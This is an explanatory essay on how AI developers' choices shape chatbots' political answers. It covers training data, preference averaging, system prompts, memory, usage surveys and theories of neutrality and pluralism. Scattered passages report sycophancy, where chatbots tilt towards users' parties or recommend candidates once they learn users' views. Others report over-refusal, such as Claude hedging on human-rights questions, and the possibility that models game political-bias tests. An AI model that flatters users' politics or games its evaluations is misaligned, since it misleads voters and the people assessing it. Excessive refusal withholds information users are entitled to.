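# How AI developers' choices of values and training can shape political opinion and consensus

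## How a developer's choice reaches a political answer

A large language model is a program that predicts what text should follow the text it is given. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and SpaceX's Grok run on these models, and people now ask them political questions, such as where a candidate stands, whether a rumour is true, or what a tax would do to prices. The companies choose the text a model learns from, the kinds of answer that training rewards and the instructions that precede each conversation. Any of these choices can change what a voter reads, even though no editor writes the individual replies. It is disputed how much this changes public opinion, and whether millions of people consulting a handful of models will end up with more similar views.

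The question "Should the minimum wage be raised?" can illustrate how a developer's choice affects a model's political answer. People disagree about how an increase would affect jobs and prices, and about how to weigh one worker's higher pay against another's lost job.

### Stance, slant and persuasive effect

A model's *stance* is the position it supports when someone asks it to take one. Chatbots often decline to give a stance at first, but may give one when pressed. For *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, researchers at Brookings, a Washington think tank, gave political quizzes to seven chatbots from 2025, and nearly all the chatbots picked an answer after one or two nudges.

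*Slant* is a tilt towards one side through emphasis, framing, wording, sources or omission, even where each fact is correct. Suppose that a forecast (invented here, like its figures) estimates that a proposed rise would increase pay for ten million workers, lift half a million people out of poverty and cost 300,000 jobs, with a likely range from almost none to 700,000. One chatbot might answer:

> Economists disagree, and the decision depends on your priorities. A recent forecast found that the rise would increase pay for ten million workers and lift half a million people out of poverty. Some employers might hire less, though job losses could be close to zero.

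Another might answer:

> Economists disagree, and the decision depends on your priorities. A recent forecast found that the rise could destroy as many as 700,000 jobs. The lowest-paid workers who kept their jobs would earn more.

One answer quotes the bottom of the forecast's range for job losses, and the other quotes the top. The answer about destroyed jobs also omits the poverty figure, and "hire less" is a gentler phrase than "destroy". Neither answer misstates the forecast, and because neither takes a stance, both would pass a test that only counted recommendations.

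Real cases are harder to judge because nobody has the forecast. A reporter for Marketplace's *Voters weigh doing their election homework with AI* (2026) asked Claude about a campaign-finance measure on the California ballot and got a useful summary that described the measure as giving candidates more funding choices. The reporter, who had covered the subject for years, thought the measure was really about the influence of big money. A supporter of the measure might think the reporter's framing was the slanted one. Researchers therefore often measure slant by comparing answers with each other, so they don't have to define a perfectly neutral text.

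*Persuasive effect* is the difference in average opinion between people exposed to an AI message or conversation and a control group, usually in points on a 100-point scale. If people who had discussed the minimum wage with a chatbot averaged 58 in support for raising it, and a control group averaged 54, the effect would be four points. Researchers have to measure people's opinions to find this effect, because readers may be unmoved by a slanted answer or persuaded by a fair one that tells them something they did not know.

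### From training text to the answer on the screen

The earliest decisions concern pre-training, the stage in which a model repeatedly predicts the next word in passages from a very large collection of documents. After each prediction, a training program adjusts the model's internal settings to make the right word slightly more likely. After enough repetitions, the model can reproduce the vocabulary, facts and arguments in the collection. On the minimum wage, these may come from economics papers, union leaflets, statements by restaurant owners and many forum arguments. The developer decides which sites to copy, which documents to filter out and which to repeat. If one side's case appears more often, the model will tend to produce it more readily, even though nobody has written down a view on wages at this stage.

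Brookings partly attributes mainstream chatbots' left-leaning answers to text from Reddit and Wikipedia. This is plausible but hard for outsiders to check. Companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models or choose sources, as Rafael Batista, a fellow at Johns Hopkins University, pointed out in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026).

A model fresh from pre-training continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given a question about the minimum wage, it might produce more exam questions. Post-training shapes how it answers. Typically, people write example answers, and raters then compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. The developer uses those comparisons to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then trains the chatbot to give answers that score highly. Developers can also write principles ("give the strongest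 case for each side of a contested policy") and have a model grade answers against them. The developer picks the raters, writes their guidelines and drafts the principles. These choices can affect answers on topics that were never rated. If raters consistently prefer minimum wage answers that open with the effect on poor households, the chatbot may learn to open the same way on rent control and tariffs, even if no rater saw answers on those topics.

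Owners and governments can influence the developer's choices at this stage. Elon Musk, who controls Grok's developer, promised in July 2025 to fix an answer he disliked and released a changed version the next day. A US executive order limits federal purchases of language models to those that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality", which gives companies a commercial reason to adjust their training. Outsiders can see part of this stage because companies publish some of their principles and test results, but Brookings objects that OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed enough about their political-bias tests for anyone to tell how the tests were built or whether a model could game them.

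The next step is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation. OpenAI is the operator of its own ChatGPT app. When a business customer builds a product on a developer's model, the customer is the operator, and it can be a bank, a newspaper, a campaign or a government department. A restaurant trade association could add the line "when users ask about wages, explain the effect on small businesses", which might tilt every later answer about wages without any retraining. Some developers publish the system prompts of their own apps, but customers have little reason to publish theirs, and users normally don't see them.

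This also complicates testing, because researchers often query a model through an API, a direct channel for software, where it may lack the instructions and tools of the consumer app. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) used an API for part of its testing of election answers and found many errors from Claude. Anthropic replied in NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG answered that it had compared API and web responses internally and found them similar.

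Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, so their answers also depend on how sources are chosen. An answer on the minimum wage based on a union's website will read differently from one based on an employers' association's. The developer, or a search company it relies on, sets the rules that rank pages, and the results can be political even if nobody intended them to be. *The ‘Do My Own Research’ Voter Has a New Research Assistant*, an opinion piece in the trade publication Campaigns & Elections, reports that when its author's team asked Google's AI what Jack Ciattarelli, the Republican candidate for governor of New Jersey in 2025, would do on healthcare, the answer cited none of his own pages. Its sources included the state's AFL-CIO labour federation and Planned Parenthood, both of which had endorsed his opponent. The piece attributes this to the format of his website, which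 AI systems could not easily read.

Outsiders can use ranking rules of this kind to influence chatbots' answers. NPR says campaigns and influence operations now write web pages specifically for chatbots to pick up, and IFPG found that chatbots generally shifted to less trustworthy sources when a question repeated an attack on a candidate. Answers can also change within days. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* reports that Google's and Microsoft's tools repeated an unfounded allegation against a Senate candidate, then cited professional fact-checkers once the debunking had spread.

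However, a chatbot's sources do not fully determine its political answers. Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's platform Truth Social, cited only a handful of outlets in the Brookings test, all conservative, yet it scored left of centre on both quizzes. Brookings saw little sign that anyone had retrained the underlying system, so its earlier training most likely outweighed its sources, at least on multiple-choice questions. This stage is the easiest to inspect because links show readers which pages an answer cites, though not why the system left out others.

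Lastly, the answer depends on who is asking. ChatGPT's memory draws on a user's earlier conversations, including details that the user never asked it to keep. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) measured the political effects in an audit, a systematic test that puts a fixed set of questions to a model. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races installed a browser extension that sent election questions through their own accounts. It sent each question twice with memory on and twice with it off, so that the researchers could measure how much ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary anyway. Two language models from different companies then rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They were not told which answers had used memory.

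With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the ratings spread. That shift is small, and among Republicans alone it was not statistically clear. AI models judged the answers, and the researchers call the results preliminary. The slant seems to have come from emphasis. For Democratic users, the share of answers that named the Republican candidate first fell from 56% to 48%. The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, and neither the political lean of the cited sites nor the tone about each candidate changed.

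Users can turn memory off, but the developer decides what it stores, and even with memory off, a model often has access to the user's full name and approximate location. Users also steer a model's answers deliberately. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a Democrat in Los Angeles asked Claude for well-regarded progressive sources and for strategic options in the mayoral primary, and that it advised her to vote for the incumbent. David Rand, a Cornell professor, told Marketplace that he keeps a standing instruction in his settings to tell him what is true rather than what he wants to hear.

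A Yale study suggests that a longer conversation can change a chatbot's answer considerably. Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية* reports that about 2,500 weekly chatbot users in 35 states talked to four chatbots in October 2026. When users asked for a pick without giving their views, only Grok recommended a candidate with any regularity, in 14% of such conversations. Once users had shared their political positions, ChatGPT did so in 79% and Claude in 40%. The Princeton audit's much lower figure, 2 in 576, came from fixed questions that mentioned at most one priority, whereas the Yale participants could keep talking. NPR saw the same pattern in a small test, in which five chatbots declined to recommend candidates when first asked, but four produced lists after the reporter claimed to be in a hurry. A test that stops at the first reply will miss such changes. Outsiders can see what other users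 receive only if those users share it, so the Princeton team had to work through people's own accounts.

### When an answer should stay complex

An answer keeps a question's complexity if it gives several positions with their best reasons, separates disputes of fact from disputes of value, and states uncertainty. On the minimum wage, for example, some people want a higher national floor, others would leave the matter to states and cities, others prefer to top up low pay through the tax system, and a few would abolish the minimum. How many jobs a given rise would eliminate is a question of fact, though a hard one. Two people can accept the same forecast and still disagree about whether a pay rise for thirty workers justifies the loss of one job, which is a question of value. A good answer would add that the effect depends on the size of the rise and on local wages, so experience with small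 increases is a poor guide to large ones.

Someone who asks for two sentences should get two sentences, which can still name the trade-off and say that the evidence is mixed. Shorter answers are more likely to be slanted, though, because a writer with room for only one number has to choose which one to include.

Questions about settled facts call for a plain answer. A voter asking about a deadline needs the correct date rather than a survey of perspectives. AFP cites a test in which Gemini 3.6 Flash gave election day, 3 November, as the deadline to request a mail-in ballot in Pennsylvania. The actual deadline was a week earlier.

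Listing two sides can also mislead. A reply that gave the cases for and against the claim that voting machines were rigged would make the claim seem more credible than the evidence warrants. AFP reports that, in research by the Brennan Center for Justice, leading chatbots disputed that claim even when challenged repeatedly. Similarly, economists disagree about moderate increases in the minimum wage, but a chatbot that presented them as evenly split over a minimum of $100 an hour would be inventing a controversy. A two-sided format also misleads when there are more than two serious positions, or when it presents only the weakest version of one side.

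The developer makes many of the decisions about which questions count as settled, through rater guidelines, written principles and the ranking of sources. Scholars have proposed several kinds of pluralism as standards for the questions that remain open, but a developer who applies any of them must first judge which answers count as reasonable.

### How many people ask

Estimates of how many people use AI chatbots for political information range from 8% to 40%. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) reports 8% of US adults, based on a survey of 5,273 people between 12 and 18 October. The 40% estimate comes from the National Conference on Citizenship (NCoC), a nonpartisan group that worked with researchers from the Carter Center. Lebanon24's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صناديق الاقتراع الأميركية.. 36% استشاروه بشأن المرشحين* ("AI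 enters American ballot boxes: 36% consulted it about candidates") breaks down the NCoC figure. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) and the newsletter Anchor Change report smaller polls.

| Source | Who counts as a user | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Adults who say they are using chatbots to find information on the 2026 elections | 8% |
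| Anchor Change | Voters who have ever used AI tools to learn about politics or make a decision as a voter | 9% |
| Caucus AI | Registered voters who, in May 2026, planned to seek political information from chatbots | 15% |
| NCoC, in Lebanon24 | Adults who used chatbots to learn about candidates for Congress or governor | 25% |
| NCoC, in Lebanon24 | Adults who used AI for at least one election task | 40% |
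| Verasight | Adults who did not say that they "never" use chatbots to inform themselves about politics | about 44% |

Much of the spread probably comes from differences in the questions. Pew asked what people are doing for this election. NCoC, in AFP's account, counted anyone who had used "AI tools" to search for election information, which some respondents may have taken to include the AI summaries above ordinary search results. Someone who asked an AI tool one question in September and never used it again would be in the 40% but might well answer no to Pew. A total for "at least one task" also combines people who did quite different things.

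Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* (2025) reports that 2% of adults got news from chatbots often, 7% sometimes and 16% rarely. The share of adults who got news from chatbots is therefore 9% or 25%, depending on whether "rarely" counts.

Timing may matter too. NCoC's figure for learning about candidates rose from 14% to 25% in two weeks, which could reflect a late rush of voters or differences between samples. Wording cannot fully explain the gap between surveys, since Anchor Change asked whether people had *ever* used AI this way and still got 9%. Pew's figure is the safer estimate of deliberate, current use because Pew draws its panel from a random sample of home addresses. But it understates exposure, as 65% of Americans report seeing AI summaries in search results at least sometimes, according to Princeton CITP.

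AP-NORC (2026), a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, found that daily use of chatbots rose from 6% in 2024 to 11% in 2026. Among the 8% in Pew's October survey, 76% wanted to know where candidates stood and 71% were checking something they had heard or read elsewhere. Forty per cent of them, or roughly 3% of all adults, asked for suggestions about how to vote.

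## Theories of neutrality, pluralism and political influence

A developer who wants a chatbot to be fair about the minimum wage must first decide what fairness requires. One answer is neutrality, which Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) define in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They argue that no AI system can fully achieve it.

### Neutrality as a matter of degree

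Some of the reasons given for doubting that AI can be politically neutral are conceptual. A system that treats every side with equal respect affirms tolerance and civility, which are political values. The middle ground is also a position. A chatbot that recommended a small rise in the minimum wage as a compromise would be siding with the people who want a small rise. Saying nothing tends to help whichever side is already stronger. It would also be hard to tell whether a developer had achieved neutrality, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and nobody can fully know another person's intentions.

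Other reasons are technical. Training text and raters introduce their own slants. A language model's output is also partly random, so a model could be neutral on average and still give a slanted answer to a voter who asks only once.

Fisher and colleagues adopt the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality comes in degrees and propose eight ways to approximate it. The table applies them to the question of whether to raise the minimum wage.

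| Level | Approximation | What it would mean here | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusal | The chatbot declines to answer | Withholds information, and creates a slant if it refuses one side more often |
| One answer | Avoidance | It states the current minimum but not whether to raise it | Frustrates users, and may seem to endorse the current figure |
| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | It gives every reasonable position | Produces long answers, and someone must define "reasonable" |
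| One answer | Output transparency | It gives a slanted answer and labels it as slanted | The answer can still influence people |
| One system | Uniform neutrality | It gives every user the same answer | Rules out personal advice, and the shared answer may be slanted |
| One system | Reflective neutrality | It matches each user's own leaning | Can reinforce what users already believe |
| One system | System transparency | The developer publishes the model's measured leanings | Users who know about a bias can still be swayed by it |
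| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among chatbots with different leanings | Needs a real range of chatbots, and most leaned left in 2025 |

A developer cannot adopt all eight, because some of them conflict. For example, the Princeton audit found that ChatGPT tilts slightly towards the user's own party, which moves it slightly away from uniform neutrality and towards reflective neutrality.

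Fisher and colleagues also sorted several models' answers by which approximation of neutrality, if any, they used. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave a range of views on 99.3% of political opinion questions, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without saying so on about 21%. However, GPT-4o sorted the answers, including its own, and human checkers reviewed only 15 answers from each set of questions.

The researchers judged for themselves which questions deserved a plain answer. They included questions based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and treated Claude as too cautious for giving several viewpoints on 69% of them. The declaration includes a right to "just and favourable remuneration". A developer who applied the same standard would have Claude say plainly that workers have a right to decent pay, but give several views on whether the law should set a minimum wage. People who oppose minimum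 wages might reasonably feel that Claude had already taken a side on the second question by how it answered the first.

The most serious objection to approximate neutrality is that it protects existing arrangements. Fisher and colleagues cite arguments that inaction can worsen racism in the United States, and that a neutral stance in an international conflict often benefits the stronger nation. Similarly, if the minimum wage stays the same until a legislature acts, people who want to change it have to persuade others, and a chatbot that refuses to discuss it doesn't help them. Pluralism can also protect existing arrangements if only views that are already popular count as "reasonable". Women's suffrage once had little support, so a chatbot limited to widely held views would have left it out.

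This objection is strongest when a model refuses or avoids a question, because an answer that sets out the case for change may introduce voters to an option they had not considered. The objection also gives developers little guidance on what to do instead. To help the weaker side, someone at the company would have to decide which side is weaker, and on the minimum wage both low-paid workers and struggling restaurant owners could claim to be. Neutral answers do have political effects, but that doesn't mean a company would be fairer if it picked a side.

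### Three kinds of pluralism

Someone has to choose how a chatbot will present several views, and *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways to do it. Suppose that 45% of the public would raise the national minimum wage, 35% would leave the matter to states and cities, and 20% would top up low pay through the tax system.

*Overton pluralism* means giving the range of reasonable answers in one response. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Everyone who asked would get something like this:

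> Some people would raise the national minimum wage, because the lowest-paid workers have little bargaining power. Others would let states and cities set their own, because rents and wages differ so much between them. Others would top up low pay through the tax system, so that taxpayers share the cost with employers.

*Steerable pluralism* lets the user choose the perspective. They could ask for the view of someone who wants states to decide, get a faithful argument for it, and then ask for another.

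*Distributional pluralism* means varying the answer across many responses, in proportion to how common each view is. If 1,000 people asked, about 450 would read an answer favouring a national rise, 350 one favouring local decisions and 200 one favouring tax support. The answers as a whole would mirror the public, but each person would see only one view. Sorensen and colleagues mainly recommend this approach for uses such as simulating a survey, where it is more useful than for advising a voter.

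Each kind of pluralism requires the developer to make a political decision. For Overton pluralism, Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population agree with it. A developer who relied on polling and required 25% support would remove the tax option from every answer, although 20% of people prefer it. For steerable pluralism, the developer chooses which perspectives to allow, and broad labels can produce stereotypes. A model asked to answer "as a conservative" might oppose any rise, though many conservative voters support one. For distributional pluralism, the developer must choose a reference population, and it is unclear whose opinions a chatbot with users in dozens of countries should reflect.

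Critics can therefore object that pluralism doesn't solve the problem of neutrality, because someone must still decide which answers are "reasonable". Sorensen and colleagues accept that the Overton window is hard to define, and that a poor definition can create false balance. They suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has, which in this example would mean adding the figures 45%, 35% and 20%. The objection is correct, but pluralism still has an advantage over a general claim to be neutral, because a developer can publish a threshold or a reference population that outsiders can dispute.

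Checking whether a model has really adopted a requested perspective is harder. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested how well models followed the decision processes of different organisations. In one domain, models produced similarly accurate outputs even though they differed greatly in how well they followed those processes. A model might likewise give the expected conclusion about state control of wages without reasoning as a supporter would.

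### How averaging can remove a minority's answer

Developers may unintentionally lose minority views through the way they combine raters' preferences. Sorensen and colleagues point out that common training methods aim at an "average" preference and treat disagreement between people as noise.

Suppose raters compare two answers about the minimum wage. Answer A stresses the benefits for poor households, answer B stresses the costs for small employers, and 60% of raters prefer A.

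The developer first trains a reward model on these comparisons, often with a formula called the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that the share of raters who prefer A depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores:

share preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

To match a share of 60%, the gap must be ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405.

The developer then trains the chatbot to earn high scores. With no other constraint, the chatbot would learn to give A every time, since A always scores higher. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the standard version, training maximises

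average score − β × (distance from the starting model)

where β is the weight of the penalty and the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the probabilities of the answers have changed. The solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(score/β). If the chatbot starts by giving A and B equally often and β is 0.1, the odds of A against B become e^(0.405/0.1), or about 58 to 1. The chatbot gives A about 98% of the time. Although 40% of raters preferred B, fewer than 2% of users will see it.

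The result depends heavily on the penalty. With β at 1, the chatbot would give A 60% of the time, matching the raters' split. With β at 0.5, it would give A 69% of the time. A narrower majority also weakens the effect. If 55% of raters preferred A and β were 0.1, the chatbot would give A 88% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the developer pools all raters and counts them equally, that the reward model fits their choices exactly, and that training reaches the best possible solution. It also assumes that the starting model gives A half the time. If the model started at 10%, training would raise this to about 86.5%. Pooling also discards information, because the reward model learns the same gap whether 60% of people firmly prefer A or everyone leans slightly towards it.

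The weakest assumption is that raters have only two one-sided answers to choose from. They might also see answer C, which presents both arguments. If most raters preferred C, the same arithmetic would make it dominant, and nearly every user would see both sides. Averaging would then make answers more alike, but each would cover a wider range of views. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar suggestion, that current training is compatible with Overton pluralism because long answers usually include a few perspectives. GPT-4o's 99.3% is consistent with this. But Sorensen and colleagues warn that people also tend to prefer assertive answers, which would count against C.

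Sorensen and colleagues found some evidence that post-training narrows the spread of answers. They gave models multiple-choice survey questions before and after post-training, and measured the distance between the models' answers and those of people in the United States, with zero meaning a perfect match. The distance rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, from 0.36 to 0.52 for Google's Gemma, and only from 0.40 to 0.42 for GPT-3. These are old models, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of averaging from that of other parts of post-training, such as learning from example answers.

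A heavier penalty would preserve more variety, but it would also weaken everything else the developer wanted training to achieve. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to give several perspectives in its answers. Another option is to model raters separately, as members of a jury, and then choose a rule for combining their scores. Imagine ten raters who score the answers out of 10:

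| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C (both arguments) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of six raters | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Each of four raters | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Average score | 6.8 | 5.2 | 6 |
| Lowest score | 2 | 2 | 6 |

A developer who maximises the average score will choose A, while one who maximises the lowest score will choose C. Sorensen and colleagues give a formula for moving gradually between these two rules. The jury approach needs a lot of data about each rater, and one rater's score of 6 may not mean the same as another's. Maximising the lowest score also lets a few raters with extreme views block answers that everyone else likes.

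### Who gains from cheap persuasion

The arguments so far concern developers who are trying to be fair. In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) uses a mathematical model of political incentives to examine what a governing elite would do if AI made public opinion cheap to change. Kunievsky does not test the model against data.

The model has two policies, such as raising the minimum wage and freezing it. The elite's preference between them can change from period to period. A boom might make it favour a rise, and a recession a freeze. The elite can enact a policy that has at least 50% support, so it can enact either one when support is evenly split. It gains a fixed benefit from enacting the one it prefers.

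Before the policy takes effect, the elite can pay to shift public support. The cost grows faster than the size of the shift, so moving opinion by 20 points costs more than twice as much as moving it by 10. Opinion then stays where it is until someone pays to move it again. In each period, the elite tries to maximise

benefit from enacting its preferred policy − cost of persuasion + expected future value, discounted

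The elite might be benevolent or self-interested. The model requires only that it has a preferred policy.

An invented example shows why a single elite would want a divided public. Suppose shifting public opinion by *x* points costs the elite *x*², enacting its preferred policy is worth 625, and the elite values each of two periods equally. It wants to raise the minimum wage, and 70% of the public agrees.

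The elite already has a majority for a rise, but there is an even chance that it will want a freeze in the second period. If it does nothing now, it would then have to pay 20² = 400 to bring support for a rise down to 50%, so the expected cost of waiting is 200. If it spends about 44 now to bring support down to 63%, the later cost falls to about 178, or 89 on average. The total expected cost is then about 133, so the elite would pay to reduce its majority even though the public currently agrees with it.

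Kunievsky proves that this pull continues over infinitely many periods. The elite never moves opinion further from 50%, and once opinion reaches 50% the elite keeps it there, because it can then enact either policy without spending anything on persuasion. Cheaper persuasion makes larger steps worthwhile, so the public becomes divided sooner. "Polarisation" here means only an even split on one question, and the two halves need not be hostile to each other.

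These incentives change if a second elite always wants the opposite policy and the two take turns in power. An evenly divided public is then as useful to the rival as to the elite in office. In the example, winning is worth 625, so the rival would be willing to move opinion by up to 25 points. If the first elite leaves support for a rise at 75%, the rival gains nothing by overturning that majority.

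Kunievsky calls this a "semi-lock". The lock is partial because the first elite may itself want a freeze by then, in which case the 75% majority helps the rival. Still, competition can give elites a reason to build broad agreement.

Cheaper persuasion can weaken that protection. If the cost halved in this example, the rival could profitably move opinion by 35 points, and a lock would need 85% support. If the cost fell below a quarter of its original level, even unanimous support would not deter the rival. In Kunievsky's simulations over many periods, rival elites return to an evenly divided public when costs are low, because neither can lock the other out.

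The premise that persuasion will become cheap is open to doubt. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a preprint, predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news and that lasting changes in opinion will remain hard to achieve at scale. AI makes it cheaper to write messages, but the cost in Kunievsky's model is the cost of changing minds. If opinions drift back within a few months, an elite that paid to reduce its majority would gain very little.

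Another limitation is that public opinion has no effect on who holds power in the model. The single elite never loses office, and the rivals take turns on a fixed schedule. A real government that reduced support for its main policy from 70% to 63% might lose the next election. The model therefore seems to fit entrenched rulers, or officials and donors who outlast elections, better than a party facing voters next year.

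### Chatbots and expert consensus

The philosopher Dan Williams expects chatbots to reduce disagreement without anyone planning it. Williams made the argument in "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion", an essay published in the newsletter Conspicuous Cognition on 3 March 2026 (Language Log, *AI ↔ Social Media?*, 2026). Roper quotes the essay at length in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (2026).

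Williams argues that social media helped populist movements by letting people publish without the approval of editors or experts. Voters saw widely held views that elites had pushed aside, and could organise around them more easily. Williams thinks chatbots shift influence back towards experts, because their developers compete to sell expert-level help to as many people as possible. Highly partisan or false answers would make the product less useful and expose the company to legal and reputational risks.

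If many people then consult systems of this kind, their beliefs should move closer together. The Ukrainian outlet Hvylya reports that Williams takes this step from Dylan Matthews, who calls language models an "epistemically converging" technology. Hanania (2026), in *Will AI kill off populism?*, gives training data as another reason, because models learn from almost everything people have written, but with a tilt towards sources that elites consider credible. A later Financial Times comparison of chatbots' answers with survey answers supports the thesis.

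*Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) compared 15 language models with a panel of leading economists on 885 propositions. The models usually leaned the same way as the experts' consensus, but did systematically worse when the experts were divided. This supports Williams on questions where experts have reached a consensus that chatbots can pass on. But many political disputes are about values, which economic expertise cannot settle.

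Roper objects that AI companies are gatekeepers too, and that society may have exchanged one group of media owners for another. Commercial incentives do not restrain an owner who cares more about politics than sales. Musk's overnight change to Grok suggests that an owner can act quickly. The blog From Arse to Elbow (2026) criticises the Financial Times version of the thesis for assuming that each medium has a built-in effect on how well people think. If the blog is right, the effect of chatbots could change with their owners, business models and users.

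Commercial incentives may have the opposite effect. Fisher and colleagues cite research showing that people prefer models that reinforce their own views. If so, competition also rewards *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user. In the Yale study, ChatGPT became much more willing to recommend a candidate once it had information about the user's politics. A chatbot that adapts like this might leave left-wing and right-wing users further apart, even if it gave both accurate facts. This is the most damaging reply to Williams because it accepts that companies follow the market and disputes only which behavior the market rewards.

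The value of convergence also depends on whether the consensus is right. In the 1960s, a few American television networks gave most viewers a similar picture of the world, drawn largely from officials and credentialed experts. That picture included the government's account of the war in Vietnam. Chatbots could spread a mistake shared by experts in the same way.

Williams and Kunievsky could both be right in different places, and much depends on who controls post-training and system prompts. Chatbots would be a poor tool for an elite that wanted to steer opinion if their developers profit from accuracy and can resist political pressure, but they could provide the cheap persuasion that Kunievsky assumes where a government or owner can dictate the system prompt.

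### Predictions that evidence could test

If averaging removes minority answers, a chatbot's answers should be more lopsided than its raters' preferences, and lighter penalties should make them more lopsided still. Developers could test this by training copies of one model on the same ratings with different penalties. If answer B still appeared about 40% of the time under a light penalty, either the explanation would be wrong or something else in training would be offsetting the effect.

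Researchers could test the objection that refusing to discuss a reform protects the status quo. They could randomly assign undecided voters to a chatbot that refuses, a chatbot that presents several views, or no chatbot. If the objection is right, voters whose chatbot refused should end up less supportive of the reform than those who read several views. Finding this for reforms from both the left and the right would be more convincing than finding it for one reform, since the arguments for a particular reform may simply be good.

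If Williams is right, regular chatbot use should move people on both sides towards expert opinion, most clearly where experts agree. If sycophancy matters more, users should move further in the direction they already lean. If the chatbots' owners matter more, people assigned to different chatbots should drift towards different positions.

Kunievsky's argument is harder to test, because any party that lacks a majority will try to win people over. Its distinctive prediction concerns an elite that already has a large majority and works to make it smaller. Evidence of this would have to show intent, since majorities often shrink on their own. The assumption that persuasion lasts is easier to test, because researchers can measure opinions again weeks or months after a conversation with a chatbot. If most of the effect has gone, a divided public would offer an elite much less insurance.

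## What companies say their models should do, and how they test it

OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of how their models should handle politics. These documents are good evidence of the values each company chose but weaker evidence of how its chatbot behaves. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's rules as partly a target, usually no more than three months ahead of what its models do. Training may lag behind a new rule, accidentally teach the wrong behaviour or miss unusual situations. A model can also learn the right answers for the wrong reasons. It might answer minimum wage questions fairly only because it has learned a two-paragraph format, and then use that format on questions with one correct answer. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which the company uses in training, similarly warns that Claude may not live up to it.

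xAI and Meta have published rules too, in the system prompts for Grok 4 and Llama 4. A system prompt shows the instructions a model receives before a conversation, but not which answers its developer rewarded in training, and the model's owner can quickly rewrite it. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models using Google's published specification along with OpenAI's and Anthropic's. OpenAI and Anthropic are easier to compare on politics because both have also explained how they test for bias.

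### The written rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) groups its rules on opinion and fact under the heading "Seek the truth together". The model must never steer users towards an agenda of its own, including through selective emphasis or omission. Anthropic aims for Claude to be even-handed, which means treating requests from opposing political sides with equal depth, willingness and quality. Its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) explains that the company rewards Claude in training for answers that fit a set of written "character traits", and repeats its political rules in the Claude app's system prompt.

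| Situation | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| A user asks for the model's view on a contested issue | Give context and the main views without taking a stance | Give information or several perspectives without taking sides |
| The facts are settled | Answer plainly from the best evidence | Be accurate and comprehensive |
| Values conflict | Give the strongest case for each significant view, with space in proportion to its acceptance and evidence | Give several perspectives where people lack an empirical or moral consensus, in neutral terms |
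| A business customer wants a partisan product | Generally allowed, but not for deception or targeted manipulation | Allowed within a usage policy that bans deceptive campaigns |

If a user insists that the model pick a side, OpenAI wants it to say that the answer doesn't necessarily reflect the company's view. In OpenAI's example, the model says it is flipping an imaginary coin. Chatbots do not seem to pick at random. Random answers to the Brookings quizzes would have produced scores scattered around the centre, but the mainstream chatbots leaned left.

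One of the traits Anthropic wants Claude to have is answering so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. Yet in the Yale study, Claude often recommended a candidate to users who had shared their positions. Anthropic could defend these recommendations because the users had asked for them and its list of ideal behaviours rules out only *unsolicited* opinions. But another of the traits is not taking sides on political parties at all. Anthropic calls character training experimental and revises the traits regularly, so the published examples may not match what it now rewards.

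OpenAI treats some moral questions, as well as factual ones, as settled. It says its model should state clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong, but should present laws, social norms and cultural perspectives on euthanasia without taking a stance.

OpenAI's rule for conflicting values uses two criteria, acceptance and evidence, which can favor different views. In the earlier invented poll, only 20% of people wanted to top up low pay through the tax system. If most economists thought that policy worked best, its low public support would be a reason for the model to give it the least space, and the economists' view would be a reason to give it the most.

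OpenAI also treats refusal to discuss a polarising topic as an agenda, because it "implicitly endorses the status quo". Fisher and colleagues raised the same objection to refusal as a form of neutrality. OpenAI accepts that its approach may be controversial, since the model may stay neutral on matters that some people find morally wrong. It defends the approach by saying that an assistant's goal is to help humanity rather than shape it.

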